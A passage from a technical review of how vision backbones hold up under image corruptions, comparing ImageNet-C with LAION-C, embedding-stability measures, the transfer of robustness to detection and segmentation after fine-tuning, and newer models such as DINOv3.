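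### Had the models seen the corruptions before?

ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its fifteen corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can follow this rule when training on web data. LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, already contains blur, noise and compression. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect exposure to the corruptions during training. They offer three kinds of evidence for their argument.

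They searched LAION-400M, a version of LAION with about 400 million images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found similar-looking pictures for all four groups of corruptions. This shows that such images exist, but not how common they are. Their rarity may not matter much, since a network in the mixture experiment of Mintun and colleagues needed only a small share of noisy training images to cope with noise. A more serious doubt is whether training on real photographs of fog prepares a model for fog generated by an algorithm.

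Li and colleagues also cite the difficulty of LAION-C, their replacement for ImageNet-C, as evidence that its distortions are new to models trained on web data. Recent models' scores have levelled off at a high level on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but the same models do much worse on LAION-C and differ more from one another. This is weak evidence, because a test can be hard for reasons other than novelty. Li and colleagues chose distortions that models did badly on, then tuned the strongest level until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer performed at chance. Exposure to the web also cannot explain why networks that never saw web data do worse on LAION-C. The original ResNet-50 gets about 39 per cent on ImageNet-C with 1,000 classes to choose from, while a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe gets 19.9 per cent on LAION-C with only 16.

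Their remaining evidence is a distance between image collections, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network turns every image into a feature vector, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets of vectors:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_b)^{1/2}\right)$$

With features from a CLIP model, the FID distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. This is the most direct of the three pieces of evidence, and it supports the claim that LAION-C is further from web images more strongly than the claim that ImageNet-C is close to them. Li and colleagues give no distance for clean ImageNet photographs, so it is unclear how much of the 40 comes from corruption. LAION-C also has a narrower range of objects than the web, which could raise its distance regardless of the distortion. FID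 compares whole collections, so it can miss a small number of close matches.

Exposure to corrupted images during pretraining plausibly contributes to these models' robustness, but no one has measured how much. To find out, researchers could remove corrupted images from a web collection, pretrain on the rest and see how far the ImageNet-C score falls.

Some older results suggest that exposure to corrupted images in pretraining is not enough to make a model robust. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that the average accuracy of zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-C fell as low as 24.5 per cent at severity 5. *Uniformity First* (2025) found a mid-sized CLIP model vulnerable to the same corruptions even though it was trained on LAION, and describing the corruption in the text prompts did not restore the lost accuracy. *BATCLIP* suggests that CLIP does badly because its pretraining did not prepare it for such corruptions,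 which is nearly the opposite of the explanation in *LAION-C* for why CLIP does well. Both could be partly right if web collections contain many mildly corrupted images but few severely corrupted ones, since people rarely upload photographs they can barely make out.

### Six distortions and 19 people

LAION-C uses distortions that hardly ever occur online. Each has five levels.

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the image with other pictures of a similar colour.
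- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the image sideways, displaces the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image in short coloured strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

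Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, because people cannot choose among hundreds of labels. They used 273 images per broad class and made 30 distorted versions of each, for a total of 131,040 distorted images. They tested 58 vision models on these images and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset.

For the human comparison, 19 students sat in a dark cabin. In each trial, they saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student did 600 trials, for a total of 11,400, and earned money for good performance. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. The "best person" below is the best of that small group and may be a different person in each row.

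| Distortion | Best listed model | Best person | Average person | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% | 7.0% |

The best single model, a giant version of EVA, averaged 67.5 per cent. EVA-02 averaged 66.8, the best people 55.2, GPT-4o 54.1, Gemini 50.2 and the average person 47.0. Li and colleagues call this result a paradigm shift because a few years earlier people easily beat models on distorted images. EVA-02's lead over the best people comes entirely from the last three rows of the table. On mosaics, lines and glitches, EVA-02 averages 63.3 per cent and the best people 64.0.

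It is doubtful how much of that lead comes from better object recognition. The stickers hide about two thirds of the object at the mildest level and more than 90 per cent at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that models then infer the class from the bits of background still visible. They also checked whether models and people fail on the same images, using the score $\kappa = (p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is how often both are right or both are wrong and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Values stayed below about 0.45, where 1 means identical patterns of success and failure, so the models' errors have not become much more like people's even though their accuracy is now higher.

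Masked pretraining may expose networks to something similar to LAION-C's sticker distortion, since both hide patches of an image. The four listed networks with masked pretraining, two EVA and two BEiT-v2 models, score between 34.6 and 53.4 per cent on stickers, while none of the other vision networks exceeds 24.6 per cent. Li and colleagues mention masked pretraining as a possible explanation. The advantage does not extend consistently to geometric shapes, the other kind of occlusion, on which the BEiT-v2 models score under 12 per cent, worse than ResNet-50.

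The best models on LAION-C, EVA and EVA-02, were pretrained on about 30 million and 38 million images respectively, rather than billions. EVA-02 did learn indirectly from web data, through CLIP's features. But a mid-sized transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet, scored 47.1 per cent, while a similar-sized one pretrained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4 per cent. The second model used coarser patches, which may explain part of the gap.

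The two benchmarks rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.66, which means that about 83 per cent of model pairs have the same order on both benchmarks. One would expect less agreement if good ImageNet-C scores were mostly due to familiarity with its corruptions. Li and colleagues do not list LAION-C scores for DINOv2 or DINOv3, so it remains open whether DINOv3 would keep its lead there.

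### Could any model solve it?

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had removed the information needed to name the object. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-pretrained transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent on mosaics, from 51.2 to 93.6 on vertical lines, from 69.8 to 96.8 on glitches and from 88.2 to 97.8 on the checkerboard. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 99.8 to 99.2.

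The published scores for shapes and stickers before fine-tuning contradict each other. The summary gives the network's score on shapes as 64.4 per cent, but the breakdown by level averages 12.3 per cent. The corresponding figures for stickers are 24.6 and 45.4 per cent. The scores after fine-tuning are closer, at about 90 per cent for shapes and between 61 and 67 per cent for stickers.

Most of LAION-C is therefore solvable, but at the strongest level of stickers the fine-tuned network scored only 14.3 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. One CLIP model scored 98.6 per cent on the checkerboard without any such training, so Li and colleagues can't be quite right to treat the fine-tuned scores as a ceiling that no ordinary model should be expected to reach.

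### Does exposure count as robustness?

A developer who mounts a camera on a ferry needs correct labels in fog, even if the backbone is robust to fog only because its training data included foggy photographs. For that developer, exposure to a corruption during training is a legitimate source of robustness. ImageNet-C still measures accuracy under common corruptions, but for web-trained models it no longer measures how well they handle corruptions absent from their training data.

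The distinction matters when a model is used in conditions that are rare online. A damaged sensor or an unusual medical scanner may produce images unlike anything in the collection, and a high score that comes from familiarity does not guarantee good performance on them. LAION-C is an attempt to measure how well models handle unfamiliar images, and Li and colleagues call it a proxy for unseen challenges.

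It is unclear whether LAION-C scores predict how often models fail in real use. Li and colleagues did not compare the two, and one of the distortions, which pastes 1,200 pieces of other photographs over an image, does not occur in ordinary photography. Even distortions that imitate real conditions can be poor guides. For example, results on synthetic fog did not reliably predict performance in real fog.

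Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, instead fit the corruptions to the setting where a model will be used. In their DeepBench framework, a developer describes that setting in words, and GPT-4o picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list. For example, it chose clouds for satellite images and never chose rain for X-rays.

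The ranking of models then depended on the setting. Of two CLIP transformers that differ only in patch size, the one with coarse patches did better on driving scenes (0.84 against 1.01, with errors measured relative to a larger CLIP model), and the one with fine patches did better on photographs of food (1.25 against 1.51). A single average over generic corruptions would hide this difference. But DeepBench's corruptions are still synthetic, and Koddenbrock and colleagues checked the language model's choices against a list of what they themselves found plausible. DeepBench's scores have also not yet been tested against real failures.

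### How far the embeddings move

Instead of counting errors, one can look at what a corruption does to the features themselves. Liu and colleagues, whose radius measure came up at the start, did this in April 2026 for four CLIP and two DINOv2 models. They took five evenly spaced strengths of each distortion and scaled all the embeddings to length 1. In symbols, the radius is

$$R = \min_{c}\ \max_{k}\ \|f(P(x,k)) - c\|$$

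Here $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ distorted at strength $k$, with the clean image included, and $c$ is the centre of the smallest ball containing the embeddings. They also tried the lowest cosine similarity between any two embeddings as a measure, and the findings were consistent. They prefer the radius because it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the embeddings spread out evenly enough to sum to zero, while the cosine measure reaches its extreme only if two embeddings point in exactly opposite directions.

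The distortions were mild compared with those in ImageNet-C. JPEG quality ranged from 70 down to 30, while ImageNet-C's mildest JPEG setting is 25. The strongest Gaussian noise fell between ImageNet-C severities 1 and 2.

No model's representations moved the least under every distortion. Within the CLIP family, transformers moved less than convolutional networks of similar size in every comparison. A DINOv2 transformer moved less than a CLIP transformer of the same size under six distortions, including JPEG compression (a radius of 0.038 against 0.084), but more under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108), elastic distortion and frost. The larger DINOv2 model moved less than the smaller one, whereas larger CLIP models generally moved more than smaller ones.

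Even these mild distortions lowered accuracy. A zero-shot classifier built on CLIP fell from 68.4 per cent on clean ImageNet images to 59.0 under glass blur. A linear probe on the largest DINOv2 model fell from 86.6 to 82.2 under defocus blur, its worst case. In depth estimation with the same model, frost raised the error most, from 0.35 to 0.47.

Liu and colleagues then tried to hold the embeddings still by fine-tuning. If $f$ is the original model and $f'$ the new one, they minimised

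$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(f'(x),\,f'(P(x,k))\big)\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\cos\big(f(x),\,f'(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term pulls the embeddings of clean and distorted versions of an image together. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the embeddings of clean images close to those of the original model. Fine-tuning a CLIP transformer on 20,000 ImageNet images, with JPEG compression as the distortion and $\lambda = 1$, reduced the radius from 0.084 to about 0.06 and clean accuracy from 68.4 to 68.0 per cent.

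That is a modest gain on the same distortion used in training. Liu and colleagues report the radius and the clean accuracy after fine-tuning, but not the accuracy on compressed images, so the experiment shows that the embeddings became steadier but not whether the model made fewer mistakes. Fine-tuning could have recovered only a little accuracy, because JPEG compression had lowered it by just 3.3 points.

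### Why stable features can still give wrong answers

In the same experiment, training fails when $\lambda = 0$, because nothing ties the new model to the old one. The easiest way to make clean and distorted images agree is then to give every image nearly the same embedding. The radius drops to 0.01, the best value of all, but accuracy drops to 0.16 per cent, barely above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

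Direction matters as well as distance. Suppose a linear classifier scores class $y$ as $w_y^\top z$ for an embedding $z$, and a corruption adds a shift $\delta$. The answer changes from $y$ to a rival $y'$ when

$$(w_{y'}-w_y)^\top\delta \;>\; (w_y-w_{y'})^\top z$$

Only the part of the embedding shift that points from one class towards the other affects the predicted class. In a hypothetical two-class example, the sign of the embedding's first coordinate determines the class, and the clean embedding is $(0.1,\ 0.995,\ 0)$. A corruption that moves it to $(-0.1,\ 0.995,\ 0)$ changes the predicted class, even though the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted embeddings is 0.98. If the corruption instead moves it to $(0.1,\ 0,\ 0.995)$, the similarity falls to 0.01 but the predicted class stays the same.

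*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports something like the first case. Its classifiers use frozen CLIP embeddings to score named concepts, then predict a bird's species from those scores. At severity 5, the embeddings of corrupted images had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 with those of the clean images. Yet the top-scoring concept changed in 89 to 100 per cent of images, and accuracy fell from between 75 and 78 per cent to between 16 and 29 per cent.

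The paper describes the direction of the embedding as largely preserved, which overstates the similarity for an angle of about 43 degrees. Whether a cosine similarity of 0.73 is high depends on how similar the embeddings of different birds are before corruption. *Mint* (2025) compared embeddings across images and found that corruption makes CLIP's embeddings more alike, both within and between classes. The variance between classes was very closely correlated with accuracy. A radius computed separately for each image cannot measure these changes in how embeddings of different images relate.

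Embeddings also carry information unrelated to what an image shows. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that JPEG compression and even the camera model affect which images have similar embeddings. A trained classifier can learn to ignore such traces if they lie in directions it does not need. Similarity search does not learn to ignore them, so a backbone that is robust with a classifier may be fragile when used for search.

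This may be why the larger CLIP model looks worse by one measure and better by the other. Liu and colleagues found that every distortion moved the embeddings of CLIP's large transformer further than those of its mid-sized one, both on ImageNet and on a dataset of food photographs. Koddenbrock and colleagues tested the same food dataset with a different set of corruptions and found that the mid-sized model made about 25 per cent more errors than the large one.

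Counting changed predictions is a more relevant measure of robustness than distance and, like the radius, needs no labels. DeepBench records how often the predicted class under corruption differs from the prediction on the clean image. For CLIP's large transformer, this flip rate correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (−1.00) on medical images and food, where the model was right on 97 and 86 per cent of clean images. The correlation weakened to about −0.8 on driving scenes and faces, where the model was right on only 74 and 60 per cent. A changed prediction can lower accuracy only if the original prediction was correct.

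## From ImageNet to detection, segmentation and CIFAR-10: the 2022 transfer experiment

Yamada and Otani asked in 2022 how much of a backbone's robustness on ImageNet-C is left once the backbone is part of a detector, a segmentation network or a classifier for other images. They compared four backbones, all pretrained on ImageNet:

- a plain ResNet-50
- a ResNet-50 pretrained with ANT (adversarial noise training)
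- a ResNet-50 pretrained with DeepAugment and AugMix together
- Swin-T, a small Swin Transformer, with no technique added for robustness

The ResNets have about 25 million parameters and Swin-T has 28 million. Swin is a vision transformer built for tasks that require locating objects in an image. It computes attention only within small windows. It also merges neighbouring patches as the network gets deeper, so it outputs feature grids at several resolutions, as a convolutional network does. The original vision transformer outputs a single coarse grid, which suits detectors poorly.

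For detection on COCO, Yamada and Otani used a Mask R-CNN head, which draws a box around each object and traces its outline. For segmentation on ADE20K, they used UperNet, which combines the grids of different resolutions before labelling each pixel. For CIFAR-10, they needed only a classification layer. They applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, which an algorithm can add to any image, to all four datasets and compared the relative drops in performance.

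The 2022 paper does not state the corruption severity used, but its results suggest that it was mild. The plain ResNet-50 lost 17.3 per cent of its ImageNet accuracy, compared with about 49 per cent over the five severities of ImageNet-C. The plain detector, fully fine-tuned, lost 26.5 per cent of its AP. By comparison, a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lost 53 per cent, falling from 38.1 to 18.0, when Yang and colleagues tested it on COCO-C in 2026. The 2022 drops can therefore be compared with one another but not with COCO-C results, and the ranking might change under dense fog or heavy noise.

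### Frozen backbones

Yamada and Otani first froze each backbone and trained only the head on clean images. The table gives the relative drop, in per cent, for each group of corruptions.

| Task and backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: plain ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| Detection: ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| Detection: DeepAugment + AugMix | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
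| Detection: Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 |
| Segmentation: plain ResNet-50 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 25.7 |
| Segmentation: ANT | 17.8 | 23.4 | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Segmentation: DeepAugment + AugMix | 20.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 19.1 |
| Segmentation: Swin-T | 13.6 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 14.3 |

Robustness transferred to the new tasks. Both augmented ResNets lost less performance under corruption than the plain one in all eight comparisons, even though the new heads were trained only on clean images. The pattern of ANT's gains also transferred. ANT trains on noise, and in segmentation it cut the drop under noise by almost two thirds but did not reduce it under weather corruptions.

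Yamada and Otani were surprised that Swin-T, without any robustness training, had the smallest performance drop under weather corruptions in both tasks and under noise in segmentation. DeepAugment with AugMix was better against blur, by nine points in detection and four in segmentation.

### After full fine-tuning

Yamada and Otani then repeated the tests with full fine-tuning, which they expected to erase some of the robustness gained in pretraining. The next table compares the frozen and fine-tuned results. The frozen results are averages of the group results above, weighted by the number of corruptions in each group.

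| Backbone | ImageNet | Detection, frozen | Detection, fine-tuned | Segmentation, frozen | Segmentation, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 17.3% | 29.3% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 24.4% | 5.4% |
| ANT | 15.8% | 23.9% | 23.6% | 20.1% | 23.6% | 7.0% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 9.1% | 18.2% | 21.8% | 17.8% | 21.4% | 6.7% |
| Swin-T | 15.1% | 21.3% | 18.1% | 17.2% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

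On ImageNet, DeepAugment with AugMix made the drop in performance under corruption 47 per cent smaller than the plain ResNet's. Most of this benefit remained when the backbone was frozen for downstream tasks, with the drop 38 per cent smaller in detection and 39 per cent smaller in segmentation. Full fine-tuning removed most of the benefit, leaving the drop 18 per cent smaller in detection and 12 per cent smaller in segmentation.

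Fine-tuning closed the gap by making the DeepAugment network more fragile and the plain ResNet more robust, perhaps because training on the same clean images made their features more similar. Pathak and colleagues saw something similar in 2026 with detectors that accept free-text object names. On pixelated COCO images, RegionCLIP, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, kept 35 per cent of its score before fine-tuning on clean COCO images and 55 per cent afterwards. The transformer-based FIBER-B barely changed, from 62 to 63 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean images can evidently make an initially fragile backbone more robust.

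PRIME, another augmentation method, transferred less reliably. Yamada and Otani report in their appendix that a ResNet-50 pretrained with PRIME and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way lost 22.3 per cent in detection, less than the plain network, but 29.7 per cent in segmentation, more than the plain network. They also found that a lower learning rate made the relative drop smaller but reduced clean performance, which fits the idea that large weight updates overwrite robust features.

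Swin-T had the smallest drop in both dense tasks, but its lead in segmentation is uncertain. For what is apparently the same network, the paper reports a segmentation drop of 15.3 per cent in its comparison of the four backbones and 20.1 per cent in its comparison of Swin models of different sizes. With the second figure, Swin-T's lead over DeepAugment with AugMix shrinks from six points to just over one. The two detection figures are close, at 18.1 and 18.3 per cent.

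### The odd result on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the plain ResNet had the smallest drop and Swin-T the largest. Yamada and Otani concluded that robustness is harder to transfer to image classification than to detection or segmentation. However, they based this broad conclusion on a single, unusual dataset. Researchers normally enlarge CIFAR-10's tiny images sevenfold to match the backbones' usual input of 224 pixels. The enlarged images contain hardly any fine texture for a plain ResNet to rely on, so a network trained to ignore texture gains little.

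The order of enlargement and noise also matters. Enlarging an already noisy image turns each bad pixel into a wide smudge, while noise added after enlargement stays fine compared with the object and does less harm. Yamada and Otani do not describe the order. The four drops lie within two points of each other, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so chance may explain part of the ranking.

Swin-T's last place on CIFAR-10 may also partly reflect the fine-tuning settings. This was the only task on which all four networks had the same settings, and these used stochastic gradient descent, whereas Swin models are usually trained with AdamW. Either Swin-T needs its own settings to transfer well, or part of its lead on the other tasks came from having them.

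### Size and pretraining data

Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned larger Swin models. ImageNet-22k is a bigger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images.

| Swin model | Parameters | Pretraining images | Drop in segmentation | Drop in detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 29 million | ImageNet | 20.1% | 18.3% |
| Small | 50 million | ImageNet | 15.8% | 17.0% |
| Base | 88 million | ImageNet | 17.3% | 17.5% |
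| Base | 88 million | ImageNet-22k | 13.0% | |
| Base, larger input and windows | 88 million | ImageNet-22k | 11.8% | |

Increasing model size alone helped only up to a point. Base did slightly worse than Small in both tasks when both were pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining Base on ImageNet-22k instead reduced its performance drop in segmentation from 17.3 to 13.0 per cent. Yamada and Otani suggest that large transformers need more data to benefit from their size.

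This comparison shows that robustness learned in pretraining can survive fine-tuning, at least when it comes from more varied images. The two Base models with the smaller input have the same structure, so whatever made one more robust must have been in its weights, and it survived full fine-tuning. The advantage was 4.3 points, compared with the 3.0 points that remained from DeepAugment with AugMix. This result is hard to reconcile with their explanation that augmentation stores robustness in weights, where fine-tuning can erase it, while an architecture's robustness comes from its structure, which fine-tuning doesn't change.

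### Does the architecture carry the robustness?

Yamada and Otani call Swin-T a vanilla model, pretrained without any technique for robustness. Its training was not designed for ImageNet-C, but the standard Swin recipe does use strong augmentation. It blends pairs of images, pastes pieces of one image into another, erases random rectangles, and applies random colour and geometric operations, including changes of brightness and contrast, which AugMix leaves out. The usual ResNet-50 recipe does little more than crop and flip. The plain ResNet and Swin-T therefore differ in augmentation strength as well as architecture, and the earlier results for DeiT and the original vision transformer showed how much augmentation can matter.

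The fine-tuning differed too. For detection and segmentation, Yamada and Otani used the settings from Swin's own paper for Swin-T and the default settings of two software libraries for the ResNets. In segmentation, Swin's published schedule has 160,000 training steps, while the ResNets' had 80,000. Swin-T still had the smallest drop and the best scores when they added PRIME augmentation to fine-tuning for all the networks they compared, which counts in favour of the architecture. However, this evens out only one difference in fine-tuning, and the differences in pretraining remain.

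The researchers acknowledge that they compared only ResNet and Swin. ConvNeXt is a better test of whether transformers as such are more robust, because it is a convolutional network that borrows many of Swin's design choices and is trained with a very similar recipe. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports an mCE on ImageNet-C of 53.2 for the small ConvNeXt-T and 62.0 for Swin-T. These scores correspond to roughly 58 and 51 per cent accuracy on corrupted images, although the two networks are the same size and their clean accuracies differ by less than a point. The Base versions have mCEs of 46.8 and 54.4, respectively. On ImageNet, then, a network does not have to be a transformer to be as robust as Swin.

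Newer backbones also have an advantage after transfer. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023) tested ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T in the same detector. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T were both more robust to corruption than ResNet-50, but neither improved the results on clean images, so higher clean scores cannot explain the gain.

A larger comparison is somewhat more favorable to transformers. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors. Transformer backbones were clearly more robust than convolutional ones in both tasks, except that ConvNeXt-B roughly matched them in detection. The benchmark's main score is a model's result on its worst corruption at severity 3. For detectors, the corruptions include simulated motion blur and fog on which almost every model fails, so this score hardly separates them, but averages over all corruptions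 led to the same findings. The models also differ in their pretraining and training recipes, so the transformers' lead could reflect either their architecture or better training of newer backbones.

Architecture itself seems to have some effect. In the convolutional segmentation networks that Kamann and Rother tested in 2019, Xception backbones were usually more robust than ResNets within the same overall design. But dividing models into transformers and convolutional networks seems too crude. In simulated scenes, *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) found Swin better at recognising partly hidden objects, and ConvNeXt generally better with small objects and rare viewpoints. These conditions are not common corruptions, but the mixed results are a reason not to rank the two families on a single scale.

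The 2022 result is best read as a comparison of two generations of backbone. Swin-T transferred robustness better than a ResNet-50 pretrained with extra augmentation. It is still unclear how much of this advantage came from attention, from other design choices and from the training recipe. An experiment that used the same pretraining and fine-tuning recipes for ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin could separate these factors.

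### DINOv3 under corruption

Backbones have changed a great deal since 2022, and the drops in dense tasks have become much smaller. In *GramLoop*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the largest DINOv3 model, with its backbone frozen, on fifteen corruptions at all five severities. Its segmentation score on ADE20K fell from 62.6 to 56.6, a relative drop of just under 10 per cent. Its detection score on COCO fell from 65.6 to 54.9 AP, a relative drop of 16 per cent. The ResNet-50 detector that Yang and colleagues tested in the same year lost 53 per cent, and YOLOv8s, a newer convolutional detector, lost 45 per cent.

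This agrees with the frozen-backbone half of the 2022 experiment, in which robust backbones produced robust detectors and segmentation networks even though the heads were trained on clean images. It cannot settle the dispute about architecture, because DINOv3 also has more than 250 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, was trained on over a thousand times as many images, and uses different detection and segmentation heads.

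DINOv3's losses also varied widely around the average. In segmentation, it lost about one point each to brightness, contrast and fog, but 20 to zoom blur, twice as many as to any other corruption. Some of the zoom blur loss may be an artefact of the test. Zoom blur overlays enlarged copies of an image, which spreads each object outwards, but the labels stay where they were. A network that labels the smeared object exactly as it appears will therefore lose points at the edges.

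*GramLoop* was meant to reduce these losses by running the features through three of the network's 40 blocks two more times. This improved results by less than 0.1 points on each corrupted dataset and almost doubled the computing time.

### Frozen weights with small adapters

As a middle option between freezing a backbone and retraining all of it, developers can keep the original weights fixed and add small trainable matrices called adapters. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) tested this with a DINOv3 model of about 300 million parameters on PASCAL-Context, a dataset with labels for several tasks. It compared a system that trained only the task heads with one that also had adapters in the attention layers and a module that fed the original DINOv3 features to the heads. The corrupted scores below are averages over the fifteen corruption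 types. The paper does not state their severity, but they match its results for severity 5.

| Task | Heads only: clean | Heads only: corrupted | With adapters: clean | With adapters: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation | 82.6 | 65.4 | 84.5 | 68.1 |
| Labelling body parts | 76.4 | 64.5 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Finding the most prominent object | 77.1 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 72.8 |
| Edge detection | 74.0 | 63.1 | 78.4 | 65.0 |
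| Surface direction (error, lower is better) | 17.6° | 22.5° | 13.6° | 21.5° |

The adapted system was better at every task, on both clean and corrupted images. But in the last three tasks, most of its lead on clean images disappeared under corruption. The lead shrank from 8.5 points to 2.7 in finding the prominent object, and from about four degrees to one in estimating surface direction. In segmentation and labelling body parts, it grew slightly. The heads-only system would seem more robust on three of the five tasks if judged only by relative drops, but it made more errors on all five.

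A backbone that is robust on one task can thus be fragile on another. Shot noise at severity 5 raised the adapted system's error in surface direction from 13.6 to 32.2 degrees, while the strongest brightness change raised it only to 15.8. Estimating surface direction depends on subtle shading, which noise may hide even where the object is still easy to recognise.

The paper compares the heads-only system with TaskDiffusion, which trains all the weights of a similar-sized transformer. TaskDiffusion scored 81.2 in segmentation on clean images, slightly below the heads-only system, but 57.0 at severity 5, more than eight points below it. This larger drop would be expected if full fine-tuning damages robustness, but it is weak evidence of that because TaskDiffusion also has a different head.

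### What else changes with the backbone

GLEE, which detects objects named in free text, comes in three versions with different backbones but the same training stages. On pixelated COCO images, Pathak and colleagues found that the ResNet version kept 50 per cent of its clean score, the large Swin version 70 per cent and the EVA-02 version 84 per cent. This order fits the 2022 pattern, but the large Swin has 195 million parameters and EVA-02 has 303 million, so the comparison is not size-matched, unlike the one between ResNet-50 and Swin-T.

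Researchers disagree about whether model size or pretraining data matters more for robustness. Across the detectors in Pathak and colleagues' study, robustness on COCO correlated fairly strongly with model size (0.68 to 0.78, depending on the corruption) and more weakly with the amount of data used to pretrain the detector (0.35 to 0.42). *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) reports nearly the opposite, finding that dataset scale had a significant effect and model size had no simple relationship with robustness. Both studies compare published detectors that differ in many ways at once. The two Swin-Base models of 2022 are better evidence on the effect of data because they had the same architecture and size, and the extra data clearly helped.

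The pretraining objective may matter less. *REOBench* (2025) tested backbones made for satellite and aerial images and found that masked reconstruction and contrastive pretraining led to similar drops in detection performance. The score of SatMAE, a masked autoencoder, fell from 62.3 to an average of 56.8 over twelve corruptions that included clouds, haze and missing data.

Robustness to common corruptions does not imply robustness to adversarial attacks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that a small DINOv2 model performed very well under blur and JPEG compression, but a standard adversarial attack ruined its performance on every measure.

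### Depth estimation

In depth estimation, a network predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. *RoboDepth* (2023) set up a benchmark for it with 18 corruption types at five severities and tested 32 models on driving scenes.

An earlier comparison on indoor photographs shows that models can differ widely in robustness to noise. *Global-Local Path Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation with Vertical CutDepth* (2022) introduced GLPN, a network with a transformer encoder, and compared it with BTS and AdaBins, which have convolutional encoders. On clean images their typical errors were similar, at 0.34 metres for GLPN, 0.39 for BTS and 0.36 for AdaBins. Under Gaussian noise, GLPN's error rose to 0.54 metres, BTS's to 1.59 and AdaBins's to 1.30.

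This looks like the 2022 pattern again, with the same problem. GLPN differed from the other models in more than its encoder, because it was also trained with its own augmentation, which pastes strips of the correct depth map over parts of the training image.

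## ImageNet-RIB: how much robustness fine-tuning removes

Yamada and Otani tested their networks after fine-tuning, but tests during fine-tuning show that a pretrained network can be most robust partway through. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured their effective robustness after every epoch.

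For the reference curve $\beta$, which predicts accuracy on shifted images from clean accuracy, Andreassen and colleagues fitted a straight line after rescaling both accuracies:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = A\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + B, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected by the same procedure, $A$ is 0.9225 and $B$ is −0.4896. A network with 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet should therefore score about 68.8 per cent on ImageNet-V2. If it scores 71 per cent, its effective robustness is 2.2 points.

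Networks trained from random weights stayed close to the line throughout training. Pretrained networks rose above it, peaked and then fell back. By the end, the advantage on ImageNet-V2 was gone, although the same network kept some of it on two harder test sets. Larger and more varied pretraining data raised the peak. While their effective robustness fell, the networks were still becoming more accurate on both clean and shifted images, but their lead over ordinary networks was shrinking.

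Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the ImageNet accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 from 69 to 39 per cent. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63 per cent, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

All these tests used natural shifts, such as new photographs or unusual viewpoints. Andreassen and colleagues avoided synthetic changes because they found them less realistic, and because several methods that help on synthetic changes do not help on natural ones. The rise and fall they observed may not apply to synthetic changes such as noise or fog.

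### Fine-tune on one variant, test on seven

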